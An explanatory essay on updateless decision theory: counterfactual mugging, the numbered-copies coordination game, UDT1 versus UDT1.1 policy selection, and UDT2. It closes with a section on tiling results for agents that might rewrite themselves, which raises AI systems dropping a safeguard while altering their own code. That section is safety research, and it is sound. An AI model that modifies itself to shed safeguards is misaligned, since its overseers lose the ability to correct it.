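# Do updateless decision theories need a rule for setting observations aside? Copies, logical correlation and bargaining

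## What updateless decision theory is and why copies matter

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of rational choice in which an agent ranks its options by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, even after observing something. Wei Dai (2009) gave the first version, now called UDT1, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009. Six months later Dai published a revision, UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a complete plan of action before it looks at the observation. Whether the theory needs that addition depends on how well several copies of one agent can coordinate without it.

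### Beliefs, values and policies

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the ways the world might be before some piece of evidence comes in. An *observation* is such a piece of evidence. To *update* on it is to discard the possibilities that conflict with it and rescale the others so that they again sum to one: someone who gives a fair coin a probability of 1/2 for tails, and then sees tails, moves that figure to 1. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and in the examples below dollars will do. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each would be if the agent performed the act:

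EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, if act) × U(outcome)

A *policy* specifies an output for every input an agent might receive. The *input* is everything the agent has observed or remembers that its decision procedure has not yet processed. For example, an agent that might see heads or tails and can answer yes or no has four policies: always yes, always no, yes only on heads, and yes only on tails.

Much of the dispute in decision theory is about the word "if" in the formula. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper on a close relative of UDT, treats the main theories as different ways of interpreting that word. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) imagines changing the act and everything it would cause while holding the rest of the world fixed. She picks the act with the best effects. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) asks how probable each outcome is given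 that she performs the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. She picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. In their usual forms, both theories have the agent update on her observations before choosing.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case against updating is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices correctly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You learn of the arrangement only when Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails. The game will not repeat, and you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

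| | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior | Value after updating on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The disagreement is entirely between the last two columns. An agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero, so it counts only the $100 loss and refuses to pay. An updateless agent keeps heads and tails at one half each, calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and pays even though it knows the coin landed tails.

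Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, yet both would have agreed to pay had someone asked them early enough. The entry on UDT in the wiki of LessWrong works out how early. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running the scan. A CDT agent agrees to pay if it can commit itself before the scan, since its commitment then causes the scanned version to pay too. After the scan it refuses, even if nobody has yet seen the coin. An EDT agent agrees right up to the moment it learns the result, because it regards its own choice as evidence about the simulation's, and then it changes its mind. (All this assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is itself the simulation. If it does give weight to that, followers of both theories can end up paying.)

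Nesov left open whether paying is rational, and the readers who replied disagreed. One argued that if Omega instead announced "heads, but you get nothing, because you would have refused", you would wish you were someone who pays, and that being such a person means paying when the time comes. Another saw no answer to the fact that the coin had already landed and paying would gain nothing. A further objection introduces a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. If the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is p, payers expect $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusers $10,000 × p, so refusing is the better policy once p exceeds about one third. That seems right, but it is an objection to a particular prior more than to the use of priors. Either way, the instruction to set the observation aside only matters to someone who has already accepted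 the updateless answer.

An agent that never updates still takes account of evidence, such as its cards in blackjack. The prior expected utility of giving output Y on input X is the sum of two parts, one from the worlds where something runs the agent's program on X and one from the worlds where nothing does. The second part is the same for every option, because Y makes no difference in those worlds. If the first part comes only from the worlds in which the agent really observes X, and from all of them, it equals the expected utility after updating, multiplied by the prior probability of X. Multiplying every option's expected utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change their order, so the agent then chooses exactly as an updating agent would.

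Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a higher score for more accurate probabilities. After one red ball, its answer affects only the orders of drawing that begin with red, and the best answer across those orders is 4/9, the same as Bayesian updating gives. In counterfactual mugging, updateless reasoning and Bayesian updating give different results because the agent's answer to "the coin fell tails, will you pay?" also has consequences in a world where the coin fell heads.

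### What counts as a copy

Dai has the agent think of itself as a program, S, which receives an input X and must return an output Y, and think of the world as a larger program that runs S at one or more places. The agent asks what follows, anywhere in the world program, from S returning Y on X, rather than what its body will bring about. Every place that runs S on X gets Y, and so does every place that runs a differently written program on X if that program always gives the same answers as S. Dai calls this wider class of effects *logical consequences*.

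On this view, a duplicate of the agent in another room, a computer simulation of it and a predictor's model of it are all *instances* of one program: each runs the same procedure on some input. The predictor's model is the less obvious case, since Omega might reason about the agent without simulating it. But the agent's decision affects Omega's payment only through the answer Omega arrives at, and a reliable model arrives at the agent's answer. The pseudonymous cousin_it sums up the resulting attitude as "You're all your copies at once." A reader of cousin_it's post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) was puzzled that a choice made on seeing tails could affect a world of heads, where nobody sees tails. Another commenter, pengvado, replied that when Omega works out what the agent would do on seeing tails, this reasoning is itself an instance of the agent with "tails" as its input, running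 in the heads world, where that input is false.

*Logical correlation* is the link between such instances. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them and they may differ in design, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other shows it too. The link is weaker if one calculator is unreliable, as it is with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The colours of two pink calculators are not linked in this way, because if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

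The calculators agree because they are doing the same sum. If one were calculating 6288 + 1049 instead, a person could still infer its answer from the other's, but only by knowing something about addition. Similarly, two instances of S must return the same output if they have the same input, but if their inputs differ, whether their outputs match depends on S.

S is a fixed program, so it can return only one output on a given input, and asking what would follow if it returned another means supposing something mathematically false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. They concede this, and describe working out which things depend in this way on which others as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures,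 even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. Dai assigns the probabilities to a component he calls "mathematical intuition", and says that how it works is unsolved. An appeal to logical correlation is therefore only as good as those probabilities. It is hard to see how they could make agreement between two runs of one program on the same input anything but certain, but other cases leave room for doubt.

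### The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

That clear case is enough to settle one famous problem. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Both know they reason the same way.

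A follower of CDT holds the twin's choice fixed. Defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and they leave with $1,000 each. An agent that takes account of logical correlation instead asks what conclusion their shared reasoning should reach. Since both will act on that conclusion, they will either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each or both defect and get $1,000 each, so the agent cooperates. A follower of EDT also cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too.

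The players succeed here through correlation alone, without any policy or prior agreement. But the game is easy because they face the same input, so they are bound to act alike, and because acting alike gives them the best outcome.

### Not updating and not reading

People use the word "updateless" for two separate things. In the first, the agent keeps its prior, so it does not raise the probability of tails to 1 when it sees tails. In the second, the agent sets aside what it has seen, chooses a whole policy, and only then looks at its input to see which part of the policy applies. An agent can keep its prior without setting its observations aside.

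UDT1 works this way. On receiving X, the agent finds the places in the world program that run S on X, considers each output Y it might return there, and picks the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. The LessWrong wiki entry describes this as dropping the observation, which is true of the probabilities but easy to misread, because X still determines which input the agent is choosing an output for. In the main equation in Yudkowsky and Soares, a new observation likewise changes which output the agent imagines varying but not her probabilities.

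Their worked example shows an agent reading its input and coming to no harm. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, right 99% of the time, expected the agent to leave A behind on seeing B full; otherwise B is empty. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees that B is full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing B empty. By the prior, leaving A behind on seeing B full is worth

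0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

and taking both is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

She leaves A behind. Her answer to the other input, "B is empty", affects both sums through q, but no value of q between 0 and 1 comes close to reversing the result. She can choose an output for only the input she observes without losing anything.

The other cases are just as simple. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for a decision on only one input, and the twins in the prisoner's dilemma receive the same input. An agent needs to leave its input unread only if the best output on one input depends on what the same program returns on another, so none of these examples could show that need. Yudkowsky and Soares remark in a footnote that they would prefer their agents to choose among policies, and that this matters in certain dilemmas with several agents,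 though not in any they discuss. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalises UDT1.1 as an agent that computes the best policy before it uses any input.

Dai did not at first think the agent had to do this. *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts, quotes him explaining that he had assumed the best overall strategy would "fall out of" the choice of single outputs, because UDT1 already accounts for the logical correlation between instances. Then he found an apparent counter-example, a game in which two copies with different numbers are paid only if they choose differently. The game raises the question of whether an agent that does not update its prior on what it observes also needs a rule against reading the observation until it has chosen a policy.

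## How the first version fails when copies must choose differently

UDT1 chooses one output at a time, for the input it has just received. Dai's game shows how this can fail, and the easiest way to find the fault is to write the theory out as a procedure and run it by hand.

### UDT1 as a procedure

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives the agent a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, one for each way the universe might be. An *execution history* is a complete record of what happens when one of these programs runs. Let E be a list of histories, one for each program, and let U(E) be how much the agent values that list.

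The remaining part is mathematical intuition, which McAllister writes as a function M. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned output Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities sum to one. On receiving X, the agent works out, for every output Y it could return,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every list E,

and returns the Y with the highest total. Dai describes a brute-force search only for simplicity. He also calls expected utility a temporary placeholder, until someone finds the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

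The prior in this formula is part of U. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U(E) is an average over the world programs, weighted by their prior probabilities. The input enters the formula only through M, so seeing tails in counterfactual mugging leaves the heads program's weight at 1/2.

In M, X identifies the output that the agent is supposing. But supposing that S returns Y on X may also carry information about what S returns on some other input. The procedure relies on M to determine what that information is, and its definition doesn't constrain the answer. This does no harm when only one input matters, as in counterfactual mugging, but it can in Dai's game, which has two inputs.

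### The numbered-copies game

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

The copies run the same program and want the same result, so their interests don't conflict. A single world program runs S once on input 1 and once on input 2, and it has four possible histories.

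| Copy 1 returns | Copy 2 returns | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Take copy 1. Supposing that it returns A eliminates the two histories in which it returns B, and M has to divide its probability between the two that remain. The same happens when it supposes B. Counting one copy's winnings (counting both would double every figure and change nothing), the options are worth

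A: $10 × the probability that copy 2 returns B, if copy 1 returns A

B: $10 × the probability that copy 2 returns A, if copy 1 returns B.

Everything now depends on what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Dai takes the two possible answers in turn.

Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Copy 1 therefore expects copy 2 to make the same choice it does, so both options are worth $0. The agent concludes that it cannot win, even though it would win if one copy chose A and the other chose B.

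Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options are now worth $10, so the agent is indifferent between them and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way about its own number, finds the same tie, and might as well take A too. Both copies then take A, and each gets nothing instead of the $10 it expected.

The second branch ends badly only if the copies break the tie in the same way. In McAllister's statement of UDT1, the agent returns the output with the highest total, but there is no rule for ties, so Dai has shown only that UDT1 may fail here. Still, a program that breaks ties without using its number, for instance by alphabetical order, will always return the same letter on both inputs.

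The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies went well because both copies received the same input. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) draws the general lesson from that game that when an agent supposes it selects some action, it should suppose that every instance of its decision process selects that action.

If the agent applies that advice to the numbered copies without qualification, it ends up in Dai's first branch. The advice is right for instances with the same input but too strong for instances with different inputs, because one program can return A on input 1 and B on input 2, which is one of the two results the agent most prefers here.

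### Why the strength of the correlation makes no difference

Let q be the probability that the other copy chooses differently, and suppose that q is the same whichever option this copy takes. Dai's two branches are the extreme cases, q = 0 in the first and q = 1 in the second. A and B are each worth $10q. An agent with no idea how the two outputs are related might put q at 1/2, which makes each option worth $5. A higher q raises the value of both options by the same amount, so no symmetric correlation, however strong, can give the agent a reason to prefer A to B.

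The tie breaks only if the agent's beliefs favour one letter. Suppose copy 1 treats copy 2's choice as independent of its own and thinks copy 2 will return B with probability 0.6. Then A is worth $6 and B is worth $4, so copy 1 takes A. For the plan to work, copy 2 must expect A from copy 1. If each copy expects B from the other, both take A and lose. So the agent needs beliefs that treat the numbers 1 and 2 differently, such that the two copies expect different letters from each other. UDT1 has no step that produces such beliefs, although several people later tried to build them into M.

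Randomising partly solves the problem. If each copy independently picks A with probability r, they choose differently with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 1/2. Two copies tossing fair coins average $5 each. That is better than a guaranteed $0, but copies that had settled on "A for number 1, B for number 2" would get $10 each every time.

Other theories that choose a single output can have the same problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes in a footnote that functional decision theory, in its published form, chooses an action for the current observation rather than a whole decision rule. In the numbered-copies game, copy 1 would therefore vary its output on 1 when comparing options, and its output on 2 would change only if the agent's graph of logical dependences connected the two. Yudkowsky and Soares take that graph as given, much as Dai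 takes M as given. In 2010 Dai suspected that timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, had the same bug, but he didn't think he understood the theory well enough to be definite.

### Ten dollars or twenty

UDT1 can also have trouble when there is no tie, as an example from the LessWrong wiki shows. Someone tosses a coin, shows the result to a UDT1 agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

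The best plan is clearly to take $20 whichever way the coin lands. Yet according to the wiki entry, UDT1 can take the $10, depending on its prior, specifically what it expects of its own actions. An agent that is still deciding what to do cannot already know what it does in every possible situation, but it has some expectations, just as a person knows that she is unlikely to walk into a wall.

Suppose that the agent sees heads, treats its twin's choice as independent of its own, and thinks the twin takes $10 with probability p. The choices are then worth

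$10 option: 10 × p

$20 option: 20 × (1 − p).

Taking $10 is worth more when 10p > 20 − 20p, that is, when p is above 2/3. With p = 0.9, taking $10 is worth $9 and taking $20 is worth $2. (The coin might have landed tails, with the heads-seeing instance as the simulation, but the calculation is the same in that world, so averaging over the two doesn't change the result.) If the agent has the same opinion of its twin when it sees tails, it takes $10 then as well, so it receives $10 and its low expectations of itself are confirmed.

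Alphabetical order or any other tie-breaking rule is useless here, because the agent strictly prefers the worse outcome. Logical correlation, on the other hand, can help a great deal. Suppose that with probability c the twin will give whichever answer the agent supposes itself to give, and that otherwise the twin acts independently, as before. The two choices are then worth

$10 option: 10 × [c + (1 − c)p]

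$20 option: 20 × [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

At p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, these come to $9.50 and $11, so the agent takes the $20 option. When c is above one half, the $20 option is better however pessimistic the agent is about its twin, even at p = 1. An agent that is sure its twin will match it compares $10 with $20.

UDT1 therefore fails in the two games for different reasons. In the coin game, the instances need to match and one way of matching is better than the other, so the agent chooses correctly if it believes strongly enough that they will match. But UDT1 does not guarantee this belief, because the instances have different inputs and M may treat them as independent. In the game with numbered copies, the instances need to differ and there are two equally good ways to do so. The agent could know exactly how strongly the outputs are correlated and still have no basis for choosing.

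### Do the labels already break the symmetry?

Many of the first readers to reply to Dai thought the numbered-copies game was easy. One rejected the appeal to symmetry, arguing that being number 1 and being number 2 are different situations, and that giving A to 1 and B to 2 makes more sense than the reverse. Another thought of pairing A with 1 and B with 2 unprompted, from the usual numbering of the alphabet. He took this as a sign that his copy would think of it too, and chose A. A third suggested putting the players and the options in alphabetical order, so that the first player takes the first option and the second takes the second.

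Other readers asked what would happen if Omega used labels with no agreed order, such as spades and clubs. This is a problem for two different programs, which may store and sort the symbols differently, but not for exact copies, because they will both use the same order, however arbitrary it is.

Dai agreed that the right answer was easy to find. He wanted to know whether an agent could reach it by considering logical correlation alone, and never meant the example to be hard in the way that Newcomb's problem (the puzzle about a predictor and two boxes) is. He also complained that people tended to say how they themselves would decide, when the task was to design an algorithm that would handle this problem and every other one it might be given. One reader maintained that the two implications need not mirror each other. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would then have to treat them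 differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

One critic still argued that the goal is just to make the right decisions, and that maximising expected utility achieves this as long as the agent has a suitable habit for breaking ties. He added that an agent without the habit would try to acquire it. Dai thought this came close to telling the agent to use the best decision theory without saying what that theory is.

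The critic is right that a habit would win this game. A different reader proposed a variation that helps to decide whether a habit would also work as a general method. The numbers stay the same, but Omega pays when the copies give the *same* answer. If the copies differ with probability q whichever option this copy takes, each option is now worth $10(1 − q). The options tie again, so the habit determines the result in both games.

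| How the copies break ties | Omega pays for different answers | Omega pays for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both take A | $10 lost: each gets $0 | Each gets $10 |
| Copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B | Each gets $10 | $10 lost: each gets $0 |

Any fixed habit gives the two numbers either the same letter or different letters, so it wins one of these games and loses the other. The labels do distinguish the copies, as the readers insisted, but to know whether to use the distinction, the agent has to look at what Omega pays for each *pair* of answers. The reader who matched 1 with A had done this without saying so. He chose a letter for each number, and only then looked up his own.

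## Choosing a whole policy before reading the input

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, makes every agent do what that reader did, whatever game it is playing.

### UDT1.1 as a procedure

McAllister writes out both versions, which differ in two ways. UDT1.1 adds a set of policies that the agent might, for all it knows, be following. M also takes a policy f instead of an input and an output, so M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent followed f. On receiving X, the agent goes through four steps.

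1. It stores X without reading it.
2. For every policy f in the set, it computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every list E.
3. It picks the policy with the highest total, f\*. If several policies tie, it takes the one that comes first in some fixed order.
4. It reads X and returns f\*(X).

(The fixed order in step 3 is an addition. McAllister has no rule for ties here either, and Dai just has both copies settle on the same policy.) Steps 2 and 3 don't use X, so an agent that remembers f\* can look up its answer to any later input without calculating another expected utility.

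The numbered-copies game has two inputs and two outputs, so it has four policies. Below, "AB" means the policy that outputs A on input 1 and B on input 2.

| Policy | Copy 1 returns | Copy 2 returns | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA tie, and alphabetical order picks AB. Copy 1 then reads its number and returns A, copy 2 reads its number and returns B, and each gets $10.

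Both copies arrive at AB because they run the same calculation on the same data until the end of step 3, like the two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. They use their numbers only at step 4, where they need to do different things. There is still a tie, as there was under UDT1, but it is now between *policies* instead of *letters*. Breaking it in the same way no longer makes the copies return the same letter, because they both choose the same policy, which assigns each of them a different letter.

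The same tie-breaking rule also wins the variation in which Omega pays for matching answers, where a fixed habit of matching letters to numbers would fail. AA and BB are then worth $10 each, alphabetical order picks AA, and both copies return A. In the coin game, taking $20 on both heads and tails is worth $20, taking $10 on both is worth $10, and the two policies that take different amounts on heads and tails are worth nothing. The agent's low opinion of its twin led UDT1 to take the $10, but it doesn't affect this calculation, because supposing a whole policy already settles what the twin does.

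UDT1.1 doesn't need M to determine what S(1) = A implies about S(2), as UDT1 did. M's other tasks, such as predicting how a predictor would respond, are as hard as before. UDT1.1 also still relies on logical correlation, since the agent assumes that every instance of S follows whichever policy it is considering. But this kind of correlation is easy to handle, because the instances are all runs of one program doing the same calculation.

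### What the copies must share

Dai claimed only that his fix was straightforward when every agent already has the same source code and the same preferences. The procedure also depends on two further assumptions, and problems arise if any of these four conditions fails.

Suppose the two players run different programs, and number 2's program puts BA ahead of AB in its order. Number 1 follows AB and returns A, while number 2 follows BA and also returns A. They get nothing, even though each has chosen a policy that no other policy beats. Step 2 uses U, so players with different preferences can get different totals and rank the policies differently.

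The copies also need the same set of possible inputs, so each has to plan for inputs that it will never receive itself. If copy 1's set contained input 1 but not input 2, its only policies would be "A on 1" and "B on 1". It would be choosing a single output again, with the same tie as before.

Finally, the copies must break ties deterministically. If each tossed its own coin to decide between AB and BA, they would pick the same policy only half the time and average $5 each, the same as if they had tossed coins to choose their letters.

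### The cost of considering every policy

With |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs, there are |Y| to the power |X| policies. Two outputs and ten inputs give 1,024 policies. Ten outputs and ten inputs give ten billion, whereas a UDT1 agent would compare only ten outputs for the input it had received.

An agent with a memory has far more policies to choose from, because each possible history is a separate input. *UDT1.01* describes an agent that receives one observation at a time for n steps and can act at every point before the last observation. Suppose there are two possible observations at each step and two possible actions at each point.

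| Steps | Points at which the agent acts | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. If there is no limit on what the agent might remember, there are infinitely many policies. The agent could then never finish checking them one by one, and there might not be a best one.

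In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai expected a real UDT1 agent to use something cleverer than brute force. *UDT1.01* argues that no clever method can help UDT1.1 much in general. For any policy, someone could devise an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes all the others, so a search that skips any policy might miss the only good one. The post concludes that progress depends on restricting the environments under consideration. It adds that the agent must choose its policy at the very beginning, when it knows least and is most likely to overlook something.

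This is a strong objection to running UDT1.1 as written, but a much weaker one to the theory's definition of a good choice, because we can define the best policy without having a practical way to find it. In the numbered-copies game, we can find the best policy in four lines.

### Has the agent already seen its number?

In *Functional Side Effects*, a LessWrong post, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant calls UDT1.1 the wrong correction and says he prefers UDT1. Under UDT1.1, he argues, copy 1 acts as though it had complete control over what copy 2 returns. He thinks this is reasonable in Dai's game but not in general, because the copies might have had different utility functions. When readers pressed him, he said that the agent has already seen the 1, so it can now choose only the function's value at 1.

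Garrabrant's own diagnosis borrows the programming idea of a function without side effects, which returns an output and changes nothing else. He argues that no function is quite like this. If two programs each simulated you for an hour and then output 0, but one tortured the simulation, you would care which one ran, even though their outputs were identical.

Garrabrant thinks UDT1 makes a similar oversight in the numbered-copies game. It evaluates the output but does not account for a side effect of how it reaches that output, namely that any reasons leading copy 1 to A will also lead copy 2 to A. Copy 1 should instead look for a way of returning one letter that has the side effect of copy 2 returning the other. It might find that running UDT1.1 is such a way. Garrabrant therefore accepts that the agent may end up using UDT1.1, but he wants it to choose UDT1.1 by considering the consequences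 of using it.

McAllister replied that the agent has *received* the 1 but has not *processed* it. Someone could hand the agent its input, and the agent could put it straight into external memory without looking at it, pick its policy, and then go back and look. Both copies pick the same policy because neither has used its number. He thought the choice between calling this controlling the other copy and calling it having a side effect on that copy was a matter of language. He also did not accept that UDT1.1 assumes complete control. When the agent supposes that it follows f, it asks what would happen throughout the world, including whatever Garrabrant calls side effects.

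Garrabrant then considered the case where reading the 1 changes the agent's preferences, as it might for copies with opposed interests. He said that an agent that has read the 1 should not then just forget it, unless some earlier commitment forces it to. McAllister thought instead that an agent that expects its preferences to change has more reason to choose a policy before they do, because the later preferences will be worse by its present standards. (He meant preferences about how the world turns out. Someone who wants a diamond and reaches for the wrong box is only mistaken about where the diamond is.) He also thought "commitment" was the wrong word, because an agent programmed to store the input, choose a policy and then follow it will do so without anything forcing it.

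By the end of their discussion, Garrabrant and McAllister doubted that they disagreed about anything substantial. Garrabrant had relied partly on Dai's story, in which Omega tells the agent its number before explaining the game. They agreed that the input is whatever the agent has not yet received or not yet processed. Everything else the agent knows is part of its program, and may affect its probabilities and utilities. McAllister's one quibble was that if its probabilities and utilities change, it would be more in the spirit of UDT to say that a different agent has replaced the original.

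Whether the copies agree depends heavily on where processing begins. If all of Omega's message is input, as Dai intends, the agent needs a policy for every message it might get, and the table of four policies covers only a small part of that policy. If each copy instead processes its number before hearing the rules, the copies become two different programs, one with a 1 built in and the other with a 2. Choosing before they read the rest of the input then no longer guarantees that they choose the same policy.

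They still might. Garrabrant grants that a single bit of irrelevant information seems easy to ignore, and a copy that has read its number can consider the four policies as if it hadn't. The copies only need their numbers not to affect which policy they choose. Leaving the number unread is a simple way to ensure this, but it doesn't stop facts that the agent computes for itself from affecting the choice.

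### Choosing what program to become

Garrabrant's suggestion reminded Dai of his own idea, UDT2. He had described it to a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before it does so.

Dai proposed it mainly because of a problem that UDT1.1 doesn't solve. Two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Agent A has to answer within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more time. While working out what would follow from cooperating or defecting, B is likely to simulate A all the way to its answer. B then treats A's answer as settled and defects.

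Dai thinks A should turn itself into a program, K, that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within some time limit. If B proves that A becomes K, it can easily prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. So B becomes K too, and they cooperate.

He says he isn't sure how to make UDT2 precise. In his sketch, the agent periodically interrupts its mathematical intuition and asks, for every program T, what would follow if S became T now. It then runs the best T on its input. One of the available programs is to think for a while longer and then ask again.

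Dai believes that UDT2 also wins the numbered-copies game, even though it has no built-in instruction to leave the input unread. Let T be the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". He expects both copies to become T if their mathematical intuition treats one copy becoming T as positively correlated with the other becoming T, which he thinks is a reasonable assumption.

Positive correlation isn't quite enough, however. T is the policy AB written as a program, and there is an equally good program, T′, for the policy BA. If each copy is certain that the other will become whatever it becomes itself, T and T′ tie at $10 and a fixed order among programs settles the matter. But suppose each copy thinks there is a 90% chance of this, and that otherwise the other copy acts independently and returns B with probability 0.6. For copy 1, the programs are worth

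T: 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 = $9.60

T′: 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × 0.4 × $10 = $9.40.

Copy 1 becomes T and returns A. Copy 2 has the same opinion of copy 1, so it also expects to do slightly better by returning A, and it becomes T′, the program that returns A on input 2. Both copies return A and get nothing. Each chose its program after reading its number, and a small bias in their remaining uncertainty was enough to make them choose different programs.

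Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, immediately replied on the mailing list that UDT2 was a special case of UDT1 in which every output has the form "turn into program T at time t". That seems right about how the agent chooses. Its options are more interesting than A and B, but it still picks one for the input it has read, so it can go wrong for the same reason as UDT1. A commenter on *Functional Side Effects* who recalled Nesov's reply supposed there should also be a "UDT2.1", in which the agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to transformations. Dai says he isn't very happy with UDT2 as it stands.

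Whether a UDT1 agent would rewrite itself to follow UDT1.1 depends on when it gets the chance. Suppose it knows the game is coming and can install the policy AB in itself before Omega copies it. It makes this decision once, on one input, and both copies inherit the result. Installing AB is worth $10 to each copy. Doing nothing is worth $10q, where q is the probability the agent gives to its copies choosing differently if left alone. The agent therefore installs AB if q is below 1. If it is certain that its copies will differ, it expects no benefit from installing AB and may leave itself unchanged, and both copies may then take A. In Dai's story the agent never gets this chance, because Omega makes the copies before it speaks to them.

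### Proofs that an agent will keep its decision rule

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask more generally when an agent would want to rewrite itself. They have in mind AI systems that could drop a safeguard when altering their own code. In their terminology, a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. They present their results as preliminary sketches.

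The theorem for UDT1.1 is that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour, a condition that the paper calls Policy Fairness. The proof is short. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. For example, instead of rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will press a green button later, the agent can pretend to use the iron and later press the button because that is part of its policy. Under Policy Fairness, the two policies are worth the same.

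Policy Fairness excludes worlds that reward or punish an agent for the way it thinks, including some of the cases above. Dai's program K, for example, cooperates only if the agents it simulates turn into K. An agent that behaved the same way without turning into K would get a different result, so the theorem does not apply to Dai's version of the prisoner's dilemma.

Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with the theorem. A UDT1.1 agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so there is no later decision for it to trust or distrust. They also think it unrealistic to build a powerful agent that way, because such an agent will have to do some new thinking in new situations. They would like a proof about an agent that cannot predict what it will decide later but trusts the decision anyway. UDT1 looks more promising to them for this, because it makes one decision at a time and can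 be uncertain about the rest.

An agent that follows UDT1 sometimes has a motive to change itself. In one example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is the second try and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing different colors, and it knows these payments throughout. As in the coin game, the agent can choose the worse option because it expects its other instance to choose badly. If on each try it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red on the other, pressing red is worth $4.50 on average and pressing green only $1, so it presses red.

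If the agent can modify itself on the first try, it can guarantee $10 by pressing green and rewiring itself to press green again, while pressing red can't earn it more than $5. A UDT1 agent therefore strictly prefers to rewire itself, and then behaves as UDT1.1 would have from the start.

The paper has to assume such cases away to prove that UDT1 tiles. Its first attempt assumes Policy Coordination, the condition that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each single action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it would take itself. The button game violates this condition because green both times is the better policy, but the agent thinks pressing green on this try is worse. Given Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, a UDT1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the paper concedes that the agent's trust in itself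 comes, in this proof, from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. An agent can have this sort of confidence and be wrong, as in the example of the numbered copies, where the agent that was certain its copies would differ saw no reason to change anything and got nothing.

A further theorem replaces Policy Coordination with several narrower assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one of the agent's responses and cannot set off further modifications. Making the modification must have the same value as leaving the program alone and happening to give the new response anyway. The agent knows that it follows UDT1 but need not know what it will do. It must still value its future choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what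 the move is, and consider the assumption rather strong.

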